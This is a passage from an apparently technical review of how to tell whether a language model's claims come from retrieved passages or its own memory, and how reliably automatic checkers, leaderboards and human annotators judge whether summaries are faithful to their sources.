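2. Make random versions of the context, keeping or dropping each part with equal probability. Let vᵢ be 1 if a version keeps part i and 0 if it drops it.
3. For each version v, calculate f(v), the probability that the model would still produce the original statement.
4. Convert each probability to g(v) = log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))). Unlike a probability, g can take any value, which makes it easier to fit with a linear formula.
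5. Fit the formula g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, using a method called LASSO that sets most of the weights to zero.

The weight wᵢ is the score for part i. LASSO suits this task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, the question was about the weather in Antarctica in January, and the context had 98 sentences. Using 32 random versions of the context, the method identified two sentences mainly responsible for the answer.

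Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect ContextCite not to attribute a statement to any part of the context if the model produced it from memory, so low scores should identify claims from memory. But when Abbas and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using 64 random versions of the context per claim, ContextCite's AUROC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one passage at a time did little better on that model, at 0.541.

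### When either source would be enough

Deletion works poorly when an answer is *overdetermined*, meaning that the passages and the model's memory would each have been enough to produce it. Suppose a model gives "1977" a probability of 0.95 when it has the passages. If it also remembers the date, the probability without them might be 0.90, and the fall in log-probability would be

log(0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.05

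If it doesn't remember the date, the probability without the passages might be 0.02, and the fall would be

log(0.95 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9

The score shows whether the model could have answered without the passages, but not whether it did.

Repetition causes a similar problem. If two passages give the year 1977, removing either one changes very little, even if the model has no memory of the film. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) points out that leave-one-out methods, which remove one part at a time, can therefore treat a duplicated supporting sentence as contributing nothing.

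ContextCite partly avoids this because some of its random versions drop both copies. Suppose k passages give the date, any one of them is enough, and having at least one raises g by Δ. Dropping a particular passage matters only if the version has also dropped the other k − 1, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1). With enough random versions, and before LASSO shrinks the weights, each passage gets

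w = Δ / 2^(k−1)

With two copies, each passage scores half of Δ, and with five, each scores a sixteenth. If the model can also give the date from memory, Δ itself is close to zero. A low score can therefore mean that the model could answer from memory, that several passages repeated the answer, or both. Repetition is likely because search systems choose passages for their relevance to the same question.

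Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long documents, where a figure from a chart often reappears in the text. When a fact had copies elsewhere, ContextCite gave its main location only about a third of the score it gave to facts without copies.

Yuan and colleagues also hid facts in the documents by covering them with grey boxes or, for a model that read only text, by replacing the text. GPT-6.1 Sol had correctly answered 32 questions about facts that appeared more than once in a document. It still answered 93.8% of them correctly when the main location was hidden, but only 53.1% when every identified copy was hidden. Across the four models tested, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the main location was hidden but not when every identified copy was. An evaluator who hid only the main location would wrongly conclude that these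 answers did not depend on the document. Yuan and colleagues note that hiding every copy still doesn't show which one the model read.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) call for a method that ignores repetition. They imagine someone asking the way to a café. One person says to turn left after two blocks, another repeats this, and a third gives different directions. The walker turns left. Sengupta and colleagues argue that an explanation should credit the first person and give almost no credit to the second, who added nothing new.

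Their score measures how much information each part of the context adds to all the others. They prove that two exact duplicates both score zero. If the first two people gave identical advice, neither would get any credit for the turn, although the walker followed what they said. The score is a reasonable measure of unique information, but not of where the decision came from.

### What the model knew and what it used

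The best detectors in Abbas and colleagues' comparison examine only the disputed value, such as a year. One of them measures the model's uncertainty just before it writes the year, first with the passages in the prompt and then without them. If the passages barely reduce that uncertainty, the year was probably already in the model's memory, so the detector rates the claim as more likely to come from there.

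Nearly all the useful information comes from the run without the passages. When Abbas and colleagues used only the model's uncertainty with the passages present, the results were no better than guessing on five of the six models. The detector therefore mostly measures what the model knows. Results for Qwen2.5-7B show how this differs from what it uses:

| Could the model produce the value without the passages? | Claims | Kept the original value after the edit | Did not keep it |
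|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 191 |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 199 |

Having a value in memory made the model more than four times as likely to answer from memory, so measuring the model's knowledge gives some indication of where an answer came from. But the model followed the edited passages for 191 of the 220 values it had in memory. Among those 220 claims, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.65.

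The 191 claims, 45% of the total, also limit what the main test can show. For each one, the model had the value in memory but followed the passages when the two disagreed. Before the edit, the passages agreed with the model's memory, so the original answer could have come from either. This model's rate of 8.2% is therefore the share of claims for which it answered from memory when the passages disagreed. It could answer from memory much more often when they agree.

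Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, make a similar criticism of tests that rely on conflicts. They built examples in which the model could get a name from only one source, the passage or its memory. They removed the name from the passage if the model could already recall it, and left it in otherwise. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the source from the model's activations. The probes achieved macro-F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, while classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67.

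This suggests that a model's activations contain information that its output probabilities do not, and Abbas and colleagues did not test activations. But in each of the probes' training examples, the model had only one source available. When a passage contains an answer that the model also remembers, a probe might identify the passage as the source simply because it contains the answer.

Asking the model which source it used has the same limitation. When Afendulev and colleagues gave models a document stating a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, the models answered correctly and named the document as their source at least 92% of the time. But they could usually answer the same questions from memory when the document was irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had named the right source.

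Even where the labels are clear, the best detector is not accurate enough to be very useful. Claims from memory are uncommon, so most warnings would be false alarms. At best, 45% of the claims that Abbas and colleagues' detector flagged came from memory. If missing such a claim is c times as costly as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only when

precision > 1 / (1 + c)

where precision is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50%, which the detector never reached. If missing a claim is three times as costly, the threshold falls to 25%, and flagging can help on some models. A working system also wouldn't know which value to examine. When the detector had to check every number in an answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

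### Whether support checks can detect memory

Abbas and colleagues argue that checks of source support are bound to miss claims the model drew from memory, because the model picks citations that agree with its answer. They cite the entailment model's mean AUROC of 0.51 as evidence. Three other entailment models did little better, with a mean of 0.53 across all four.

The experiment doesn't support that explanation. The edits had removed the original value from every passage, so none of the 35 claims Qwen2.5-7B made from memory agreed with the passage it cited. In the film example, the answer gave the year as 1977 but the passages gave 1952, so a competent checker should have marked the year as unsupported.

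Even a simple text search would have worked. Among the cited claims that came from the passages, 96.5% cited a passage containing the value. A search that flagged every claim whose value was missing from the cited passage would have caught all 35 claims from memory and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the others. Its AUROC would be

(1 + 0.965) / 2 ≈ 0.98

The entailment model had an AUROC of 0.53 on the same cited passages. It gave claims from memory a higher average support score than claims from the passages (0.33 compared with 0.21). The low AUROC therefore reflects weak checkers that failed to detect a contradiction in the text they were given.

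*NumPert* (2025) found that language models often make mistakes when they check claims against evidence and the numbers have been altered. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that training on altered examples substantially reduces these mistakes, which suggests that they aren't inherent to checking whether evidence supports a claim.

A more capable checker might still make this mistake for a different reason. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that language models acting as judges often fail to follow the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) observed this in GPT-4o and warned that stronger models may be more affected. A judge that has learned when *Smokey and the Bandit* came out might accept "1977" even though the passage gives 1952. Strict instructions might help. Jeripity Venkata's models followed the document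 when told to use nothing else, but that experiment tested answering questions, not judging answers.

The argument for blindness is much stronger when nobody has edited the passages. If the passages and the answer both give 1977, a checker should mark the year as supported, wherever the model got it. This follows from the substitution argument and needs no experiment. The text search would also fail to show where the model got the year, because the year would be in the passages either way.

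However, this applies only to claims that the source supports. Information from a model's memory is sometimes wrong or outdated, and a good checker would catch many of the resulting errors. If claims from memory lack support more often than claims from the passages, a low support score would be some evidence that a claim came from memory. Abbas and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because it included only claims whose value already appeared in the passages. Researchers would need a sample that includes unsupported claims and a separate way to determine where each claim came from.

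## How reliable automatic checks of source support are

A checker is any automatic method that scores source support by comparing texts. Most checkers look for entailment between sentences, answer questions about the text, or have a language model judge each claim. When Abbas and colleagues edited the retrieved passages, four entailment models did not detect that some answers now contradicted the passages they cited. People use such models to find unsupported claims, so the result raises doubt about whether even faithfulness to sources, the simpler of the two properties, can be checked reliably.

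An invented example shows how these designs work. The source has three sentences:

1. The Ferry Inn closed in March after a fire in its kitchen.
2. Its owner, Ann Price, hopes to reopen it in June.
3. The fire injured nobody.

A model summarises a source as follows: "A fire closed the Ferry Inn in March. Ann Price's inn closed in March. Insurers will pay for the repairs." The source supports the first two sentences. The third is plausible, but the source doesn't mention it.

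### Entailment between sentences

SummaC, a checker from 2022, splits both texts into sentences and runs an entailment model on every pair. As Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, describe it, SummaC keeps the highest score that each summary sentence gets from any source sentence, then averages these. If eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has n sentences, then

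Score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ eᵢⱼ

The probabilities below are invented too.

| | "A fire closed the Ferry Inn in March." | "Ann Price's inn closed in March." | "Insurers will pay for the repairs." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Highest | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The score is (0.95 + 0.35 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.47. A perfect checker would give the three sentences 1, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.67.

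The sentence about Ann Price's inn scores too low because its support is split between two source sentences, one reporting the closure and the other naming the owner. The checker never processes them together. A developer could avoid this by giving the entailment model the whole source at once, though some of these models do badly on long passages.

Paraphrase and negation cause errors for a different reason. In *FEQA* (2020), Durmus, He and Diab warn that entailment models may rely on shortcuts such as shared words. A model that does this will underrate a supported sentence that is worded differently from the source. It may also overrate "The fire injured somebody", which contradicts source sentence 3 but shares most of its words with it.

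Automatic checks can also accept plausible additions that the source doesn't support. In one of Durmus and colleagues' examples, the source reports that staff at a hospital in Wrexham were under pressure while ambulances waited outside. The summary claims that inspectors rated a ward "inadequate" and found patients at risk of harm. An entailment model gave this a score of 73%.

### Questions and answers

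Durmus and colleagues' own checker, also called FEQA, turns the summary into questions and answers them from the source. QAGS, another checker from 2020, works in much the same way. FEQA has four steps:

1. It hides a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, such as "Ann Price" in "Ann Price's inn closed in March".
2. A trained model turns the sentence into a question, such as "Whose inn closed in March?"
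3. A second model answers the question from the source.
4. The checker measures how many words this answer shares with the hidden phrase.

The answering model reads the whole source, so it can connect the owner with the closure. For the sentence about insurers, the question might be "Who will pay for the repairs?" The model should find no answer in the source, which counts against the summary.

FEQA sometimes generates bad questions. One real summary paired the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid, and FEQA produced "Who and Steven Reid could return for the premier league match?" It still caught the error, because the source named Ross Wallace instead of Marney. When Durmus and colleagues examined 100 questions by hand, about 94% were mostly grammatical and correct. The answering model was a bigger problem, behaving correctly on only 78% of the questions. Most of its mistakes were answering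 a question that the source left open or finding no answer when there was one.

In 16% of cases, the comparison scored a correct answer too low because of its wording. If the summary has "Donald Trump" and the model answers "the President of the United States Donald Trump", only two of the answer's eight words match, so the usual overlap measure, F1, would be 0.4 out of 1.

FEQA also tests only the phrases it hides. Suppose the summary said that Ann Price had *promised* to reopen the inn in June. The question "When did Ann Price promise to reopen the inn?" would probably get the answer "June", which matches the summary, even though in the source she only hoped to reopen it. FEQA can miss a wrong negation in the same way, because the "not" stays in the question and is never part of the answers being compared.

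Even so, FEQA did better than the entailment model that Durmus and colleagues compared it with. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.32 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.26 on summaries of BBC articles. The entailment model, which was weak by later standards, had correlations close to zero. According to Gharsallah and colleagues' review, a 2022 comparison on 11 datasets found that large entailment models and question-based checkers performed best and that each caught errors the other missed.

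The step that most often failed in FEQA has since improved a great deal. In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell if a passage contains the answer to a question. They used SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. BERT-base, the small model behind FEQA's answering step, reached 64.1% accuracy after training. RoBERTa-large, a somewhat larger model with 355 million parameters, reached 90.2%, and GPT-4o reached 95.5% without special training.

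Abbes and colleagues argue that small models are therefore good enough for many systems. RoBERTa-large used about a fifteenth as much computation per question as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The small models trailed the large ones by more on questions about news articles, where the best small model scored 89.2% and GPT-4o 98.1%. They also needed labelled examples from each dataset. The test runs before any answer exists, so it measures only whether the passage could support one. Even when the passage gives the date of the fire, a model could still add an unsupported claim about insurers to its answer.

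### Judging claim by claim

In the third design, which the standard Ragas score uses, a language model judges the output claim by claim. A capable model can combine facts from several sentences and recognise a paraphrase, so it should pass both sentences about the closure and reject the one about insurers.

The score still depends on how the model splits the text. If each sentence of the summary is one claim, the source supports two of three, and the score is 0.67. A finer split divides the first sentence into three claims (there was a fire, the inn closed in March, the fire caused the closure) and the second into two (Ann Price has an inn, it closed in March). The source then supports five of six claims and the score rises to 0.83, although neither the summary nor the model's judgement of any part of it has changed. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, makes the same point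 about claim-level evaluation in general and adds that the result also depends on how the evaluator combines the verdicts.

Splitting can also remove context. A judge can't check "It closed in March" without the context that shows what "it" refers to. The usual score also doesn't distinguish strong support from weak. *GSAR* (2026) criticizes it for giving a claim based on general domain knowledge as much weight as one verified by a tool, and proposes a weighted alternative. A judge that relies on its own knowledge may also accept a plausible addition that isn't in the source. This risk is smaller with an entailment model that has less background knowledge.

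### Results on summaries with human labels

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared many checkers on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which sells retrieval software and runs a hallucination leaderboard. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good summaries that a checker passes and the share of bad ones that it flags, so guessing gives 50%.

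| Checker | What it judges | Average over four datasets | FaithBench only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | Whole summary | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Each claim | 67.1% | 66.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | Whole summary | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Each claim | 71.2% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | Whole summary | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | Each claim | 73.0% | 65.3% |

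HHEM is Vectara's checker, and the table shows the open version that Vectara's leaderboard used at the time. MiniCheck is a family of small models trained for this task. Judging claim by claim helped HHEM slightly on average but didn't help MiniCheck or GPT-4o. The GPT-4o comparison is rough because its two rows used different prompts.

In FaithBench, ten models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarize 75 articles. The articles were chosen because existing checkers, including HHEM and GPT-4o, disagreed on them, which made the set especially hard for those checkers. The low scores on FaithBench became a well-known sign of how poor checkers were, but they show only how checkers of early 2025 handled difficult cases, not how often they failed on ordinary ones.

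Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge, a language model, nine other summaries of the same article with the errors that people had marked in each. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%, from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt. The method is useful for a leaderboard, which can reuse the same articles for every new model, but not for a hospital whose system summarises a new patient record, because nobody has yet marked the errors in nine other summaries of that record.

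### Whether a checker works on new data

A developer who can't label data might pick a checker that did well on other datasets. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether that good performance carries over to new data. They ran eight automatic scorers on human-labelled pairs of a generated sentence and its cited evidence. The main test used 1,610 pairs from four datasets that researchers usually treat as examples of one task. A fifth dataset, HAGRID, served as an independent check. The table gives the AUROC of four of the scorers.

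| Dataset | Word overlap | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of all eight scorers on AttributedQA but no better than chance on LFQA. BERTScore did best on LFQA, although it measures how similar two texts are in meaning, word by word, without testing whether one follows from the other. This is surprising because earlier comparisons with human labels, reviewed in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), found that word overlap and BERTScore were poor measures of faithfulness. BERTScore probably did well because LFQA's supported sentences reuse more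 of the evidence's wording than its unsupported ones do. Even counting shared words gives an AUROC of 0.80 on LFQA, so a scorer can do well there without testing whether a sentence follows from the evidence.

Ding and colleagues could not establish why the entailment model failed. Long answers alone don't explain it, since the model was the best scorer on HAGRID. Long evidence may be part of the cause, because LFQA passages run to about 320 words while HAGRID uses short quotations. But letting the model read twice as much text barely changed its score (0.531 before, 0.527 after). Another entailment model with different training scored 0.72, so the failure is specific to this model rather than common to the design.

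The study also measured how much a developer loses by choosing the scorer with the best average on three of the four main datasets and using it on the fourth. When AttributedQA is the fourth, the developer would choose BERTScore, which scores 0.69 there, while the entailment model scores 0.90. Averaged over the four datasets, each left out in turn, the loss is 0.172. Using MiniCheck on every dataset reduces the average loss to 0.044, which makes it the safest of the eight scorers, although it didn't come first on any of the four datasets.

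Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model acting as judge, did better than the automatic scorers. Its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, including ExpertQA, where none of the automatic scorers got above 0.62. However, it cost about a hundred times as much to run and gave no usable score for 72 of the 480 sampled items.

Agreement between two such judges is weak evidence that they are right. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items, their agreement beyond chance was 0.83 (1 is perfect), but each model's agreement with the human labels was only about 0.47. Errors in the human labels may explain some of that gap. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-judged cases where models and existing labels disagreed, and the researchers concluded that fixed benchmarks are a limited test.

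### Unsupported claims in clinical summaries

A study of medical text shows most clearly the harm a poorly chosen checker can do. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small entailment model compared each summary sentence with the trial record. One annotator also rated 51 record-summary pairs on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

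The average entailment score, the best of three automatic measures, had a correlation of 0.30 with the combined human ratings. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true relationship could be anywhere from negligible to moderate. For unsupported claims, the most common fault the annotator found, the correlation was effectively zero (−0.06), so the score did not track the problem that a check of source support is meant to detect.

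Williams attributes this to the kind of claims involved. A summary might add a drug's mechanism of action, which is medically plausible and contradicts nothing in the record, and the sentence would still get a normal entailment score. That may describe what this model did, but it isn't a limit of entailment in general. The record doesn't entail a sentence that is merely compatible with it, so a good entailment model should score that sentence low.

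Another problem is that the mean entailment score was only 0.16 for GPT-4o's summaries, 0.17 for Claude's and 0.25 for Gemini's. The annotator rated the summaries' factual accuracy 2.29 out of 3 on average, so much of the text must have had support that the checker missed. Plain-language summaries paraphrase heavily, and the checker had to compare each sentence with the whole record at once. If it scored nearly everything low, an invented claim could not score much lower.

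The study's main result was that adding medical abstracts to the prompt raised the average entailment score by 0.0125. This increase was statistically significant because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries. But the score didn't track unsupported claims, so the increase doesn't show that the summaries contained fewer of them.

### Detecting an error and counting errors

Gharsallah and colleagues tested checkers on errors they introduced themselves. They took 100 questions with reference answers and had a language model write five versions of each answer, ranging from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts altered. A good checker should score each version lower than the one before. The paper dates from September 2026, but its experiments first appeared at a 2025 workshop.

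In one example, the reference answer describes the Declaration of Independence. The mildest corruption changes its date from July 4 to August 5, 1776. Later versions change the year to 1781 and turn the federal holiday into "an unofficial event", and the last version replaces British rule with Spanish rule.

They compared language models that gave each answer a single score with Ragas's "factual correctness" measure, which splits the answer into claims and compares them with the reference. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores always fell as the damage increased. The six single-score models, all open and with 4 to 70 billion parameters, had correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. Ragas reached −0.87, and a version that needed less computation because it used an entailment model for the comparisons reached −0.82 to −0.83.

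This seems to conflict with Tamber and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4o did better on whole summaries than on separate claims. But they measured whether a checker detected that a summary contained any error, while Gharsallah and colleagues measured how closely the score followed the number of errors. A method that counts claims has an advantage in the second test, because the researchers made each version worse by changing more facts. The single-score judges' ratings may also have been reasonable. The example question asked which country the United States won independence from, and only the last version gets that wrong, so a judge that scored mainly on the answer would rate the earlier versions about the same.

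The experiment is only indirect evidence about source support, because it compared answers with a reference answer instead of retrieved passages. It also can't show the opposite weakness, where a score rises even though the facts stay the same. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding empty phrases like "the document discusses" raised the scores from MiniCheck and a similar checker, while judges based on large language models were fairly resistant.

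### What a flag is worth

Even a checker with good accuracy can give a misleading rate when unsupported claims are uncommon. Take an invented checker that catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. Suppose that 5% of a system's claims are unsupported. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
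| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 13.5% of claims as unsupported, but the true figure is 5%. Only 40 of its 135 flags, about 30%, are correct.

A developer who knows the checker's error rates can correct the total. If c is the share of unsupported claims it catches, f the share of supported claims it wrongly flags, and r the rate it reports, the true rate is

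p = (r − f) / (c − f) = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05

The correction is sensitive to small errors in f. If the developer believed that the checker wrongly flagged 8% of supported claims instead of 10%, the estimate would be 7.6%. The scorers' performance varied so much between datasets in Ding and colleagues' audit that a developer can't safely reuse c and f from another dataset, so someone has to label a sample of the system's own output.

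Checker errors can also rank systems in the wrong order. A second system might make only 2% unsupported claims but paraphrase so freely that the checker wrongly flags 15% of its supported ones. Its reported rate would be 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.15, or 16.3%. It would look worse than the first system although it makes fewer than half as many unsupported claims.

If one flagged claim fails a whole answer, a checker can reject most answers that are fully supported. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, and its errors are independent. It would then have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of flagging at least one claim in an answer with ten supported claims.

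Tamber and colleagues' best judge had error rates close to those of the invented checker, but it judged whole summaries instead of claims. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear, unwelcome errors (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%). Because two thirds of these summaries were bad, 92% of its flags were right. If only 5% had been bad and the error rates had stayed the same, it would have flagged about 17% of the summaries, and only about a quarter of those flags would have been right. Its false alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary articles than on FaithBench's difficult ones, which would bring the 17% closer to the true 5% and make a larger share of its flags right.

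### What leaderboards measure

Public leaderboards use checkers to rank language models by how well they keep to a source. Vectara replaced its original leaderboard with a harder one in late 2025. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and a commercial version of HHEM scores every summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In the first published results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

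The checker flagged only 3.3% of the model's summaries, so it probably flagged no more than a few percent of the good ones by mistake. If it had wrongly flagged 10% of the good summaries, at least two thirds of all the summaries would have to be bad ones that it missed, which is hard to believe. We can't tell from the 3.3% how many bad summaries it did miss, and Vectara's announcement doesn't give the checker's accuracy. The open version had a balanced accuracy of 65.8% in Tamber and colleagues' comparison.

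FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard from Google, uses language models as judges. In the original version (Google DeepMind, 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o removed answers that did not address the user's request and checked whether the document supported the rest. The final score was an average over the three judges and 1,719 examples. Using judges from three companies should limit the effect of any one model's preference for its own style. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version, for which Kaggle, a data science platform, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private.

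*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the new version. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69% to 70%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. The paper also gives error rates for the judge in a related test, which checks image descriptions for contradictions. Human annotators confirmed 63.4% of the contradictions this judge reported, and the judge found 78.3% of the contradictions the annotators had marked.

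A third leaderboard, LLM-AggreFact, ranks the checkers. Its best-known result is that a 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost, as Gharsallah and colleagues note. GPT-4 is now old, and Claude Opus 4.8's results in the audit suggest that the largest judges have since moved ahead on difficult data.

A rate of 3.3% on Vectara's leaderboard and a score of 74.2% on Google's can't be compared as measures of reliability, because the tasks and rules differ too much. Vectara counts short summaries that fall below a threshold, while Google requires a long answer that also does what the user asked.

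In both, however, Gemini 3 Pro scored no better than older models in its own family. It may have added more unsupported material. But stronger reasoning models may also draw more conclusions that do follow from the source, and a checker that relies on similar wording could wrongly flag those. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so a valid inference would break its instructions even if the source supports it in the ordinary sense. People would have to label a sample of summaries from both the older and the newer models to find out which explanation is right.

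## How far people agree on what is faithful

Researchers use human labels to test tools that check whether a source supports a text. This works because an annotator can read both and decide. Reasoning faithfulness has no comparable standard, because an annotator can read an explanation but can't see the process it describes.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators each mark the same 100 summary sentences as supported or unsupported. The counts below are invented.

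| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A: unsupported** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 86 | 14 | 100 |

They agree on 88 sentences. But both choose "supported" so often that they would frequently agree by luck. If each assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would agree with probability 0.90 × 0.86 + 0.10 × 0.14, or 0.788. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

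κ = (0.88 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.43

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. The annotators disagree on 0.12 of the sentences. Together they gave 200 labels, 176 "supported" and 24 "unsupported", so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 176 × 24 / (200 × 199), or about 0.212. Then

α = 1 − 0.12 / 0.212 ≈ 0.43

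Kappa and alpha are nearly equal here, but alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels. Both depend on how common each label is. If each annotator had marked half the sentences as unsupported, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. Scores from datasets with very different error rates are therefore hard to compare.

### Agreement on source support

For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had 11 people, most of them specialists in hallucination, label summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed. The annotators labelled each summary as consistent with its source or as containing a "benign" addition that readers would accept, a "questionable" one that people might classify differently, or an "unwanted" one. If an annotator found several problems in a summary, the worst one decided its label.

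Even specialists agreed much less about borderline cases. Agreement (alpha) was 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted labels, 0.679 when benign additions counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable summaries formed a third category.

These figures also measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. When they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their original labels if they were confident, but 0.748 still measures how far experts agree after discussion, not how often a new reader would independently give the same label.

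*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement between independent labels using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more annotators. The values were 0.39 for news summaries, 0.50 for replies in a conversation and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions. Agreement was highest for the restaurant descriptions, perhaps because their sources were short lists of attributes.

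Those kappas measure agreement on whether a text contains any unsupported material. Annotators can agree that it does and still disagree about which words are unsupported. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the smallest stretch that would need to change, and counted a token as unsupported if at least two of three annotators marked it. In one example, the source predicts "six to nine hurricanes" and the summary has "six to 11 hurricanes". If one annotator marked "11", another "six to 11" and a third the whole phrase, "six to 11" would be counted as unsupported.

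Sometimes an error has no single smallest stretch of text to mark. Suppose a source says that Ann Price owns the Ferry Inn and Tom Hale owns the Bell, and the summary says "Ann Price owns the Bell". Changing either the person or the inn would fix the sentence, so two careful annotators could mark entirely different words.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreements come from ambiguous wording. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about Angela Merkel's reaction to Donald Trump's refusal to recommit to the Paris climate deal. The summary mentions "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports this if Brexit is a separate item from Trump's comments, but not if the phrase means that Trump commented on both.

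Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists look for ambiguity in 770 sentences from meeting summaries. After two experts reviewed the results, 131 sentences (17%) counted as ambiguous, with a kappa of about 0.73. The study's broad definition of ambiguity includes unstated inferences, such as a summary in which parents "jumped in" to save a boy when the source says only that they rescued him from a pit.

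A second cause is background knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and "collected his sixth in 1986". The summary credits Nicklaus with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan knows that the winner gets a green jacket, but the article doesn't explain this.

Ding, Luo and colleagues call such sentences "Out-Dependent", meaning that the document entails them only when combined with knowledge of the world. Of the 2,044 sentences they labelled, about 9% were Out-Dependent and about 15% were plainly unfaithful. Counting the Out-Dependent sentences as unsupported would raise the error rate from about 15% to about 24%. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous in the narrower sense of having readings that would receive different labels. Koupaee and colleagues' figure was 17%,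 and much of the gap probably comes from the different definitions, though the texts also differed.

The new category still requires some judgement. E excludes knowledge of language, so an annotator has to decide whether the meaning of "green jacket" is a fact about golf or about English. In golf writing, the phrase is almost a synonym for a Masters title.

Annotators also differ in strictness. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. To test whether people follow this rule, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, had five language models score each sentence and compared the scores with human labels for whole summaries. On two of four datasets, the human labels correlated better with the average sentence score than with the lowest score for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three of the five models.

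Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but where all five models had flagged the same sentence. An annotator checked 78 of the flagged sentences against their sources and confirmed that 61 were unsupported.

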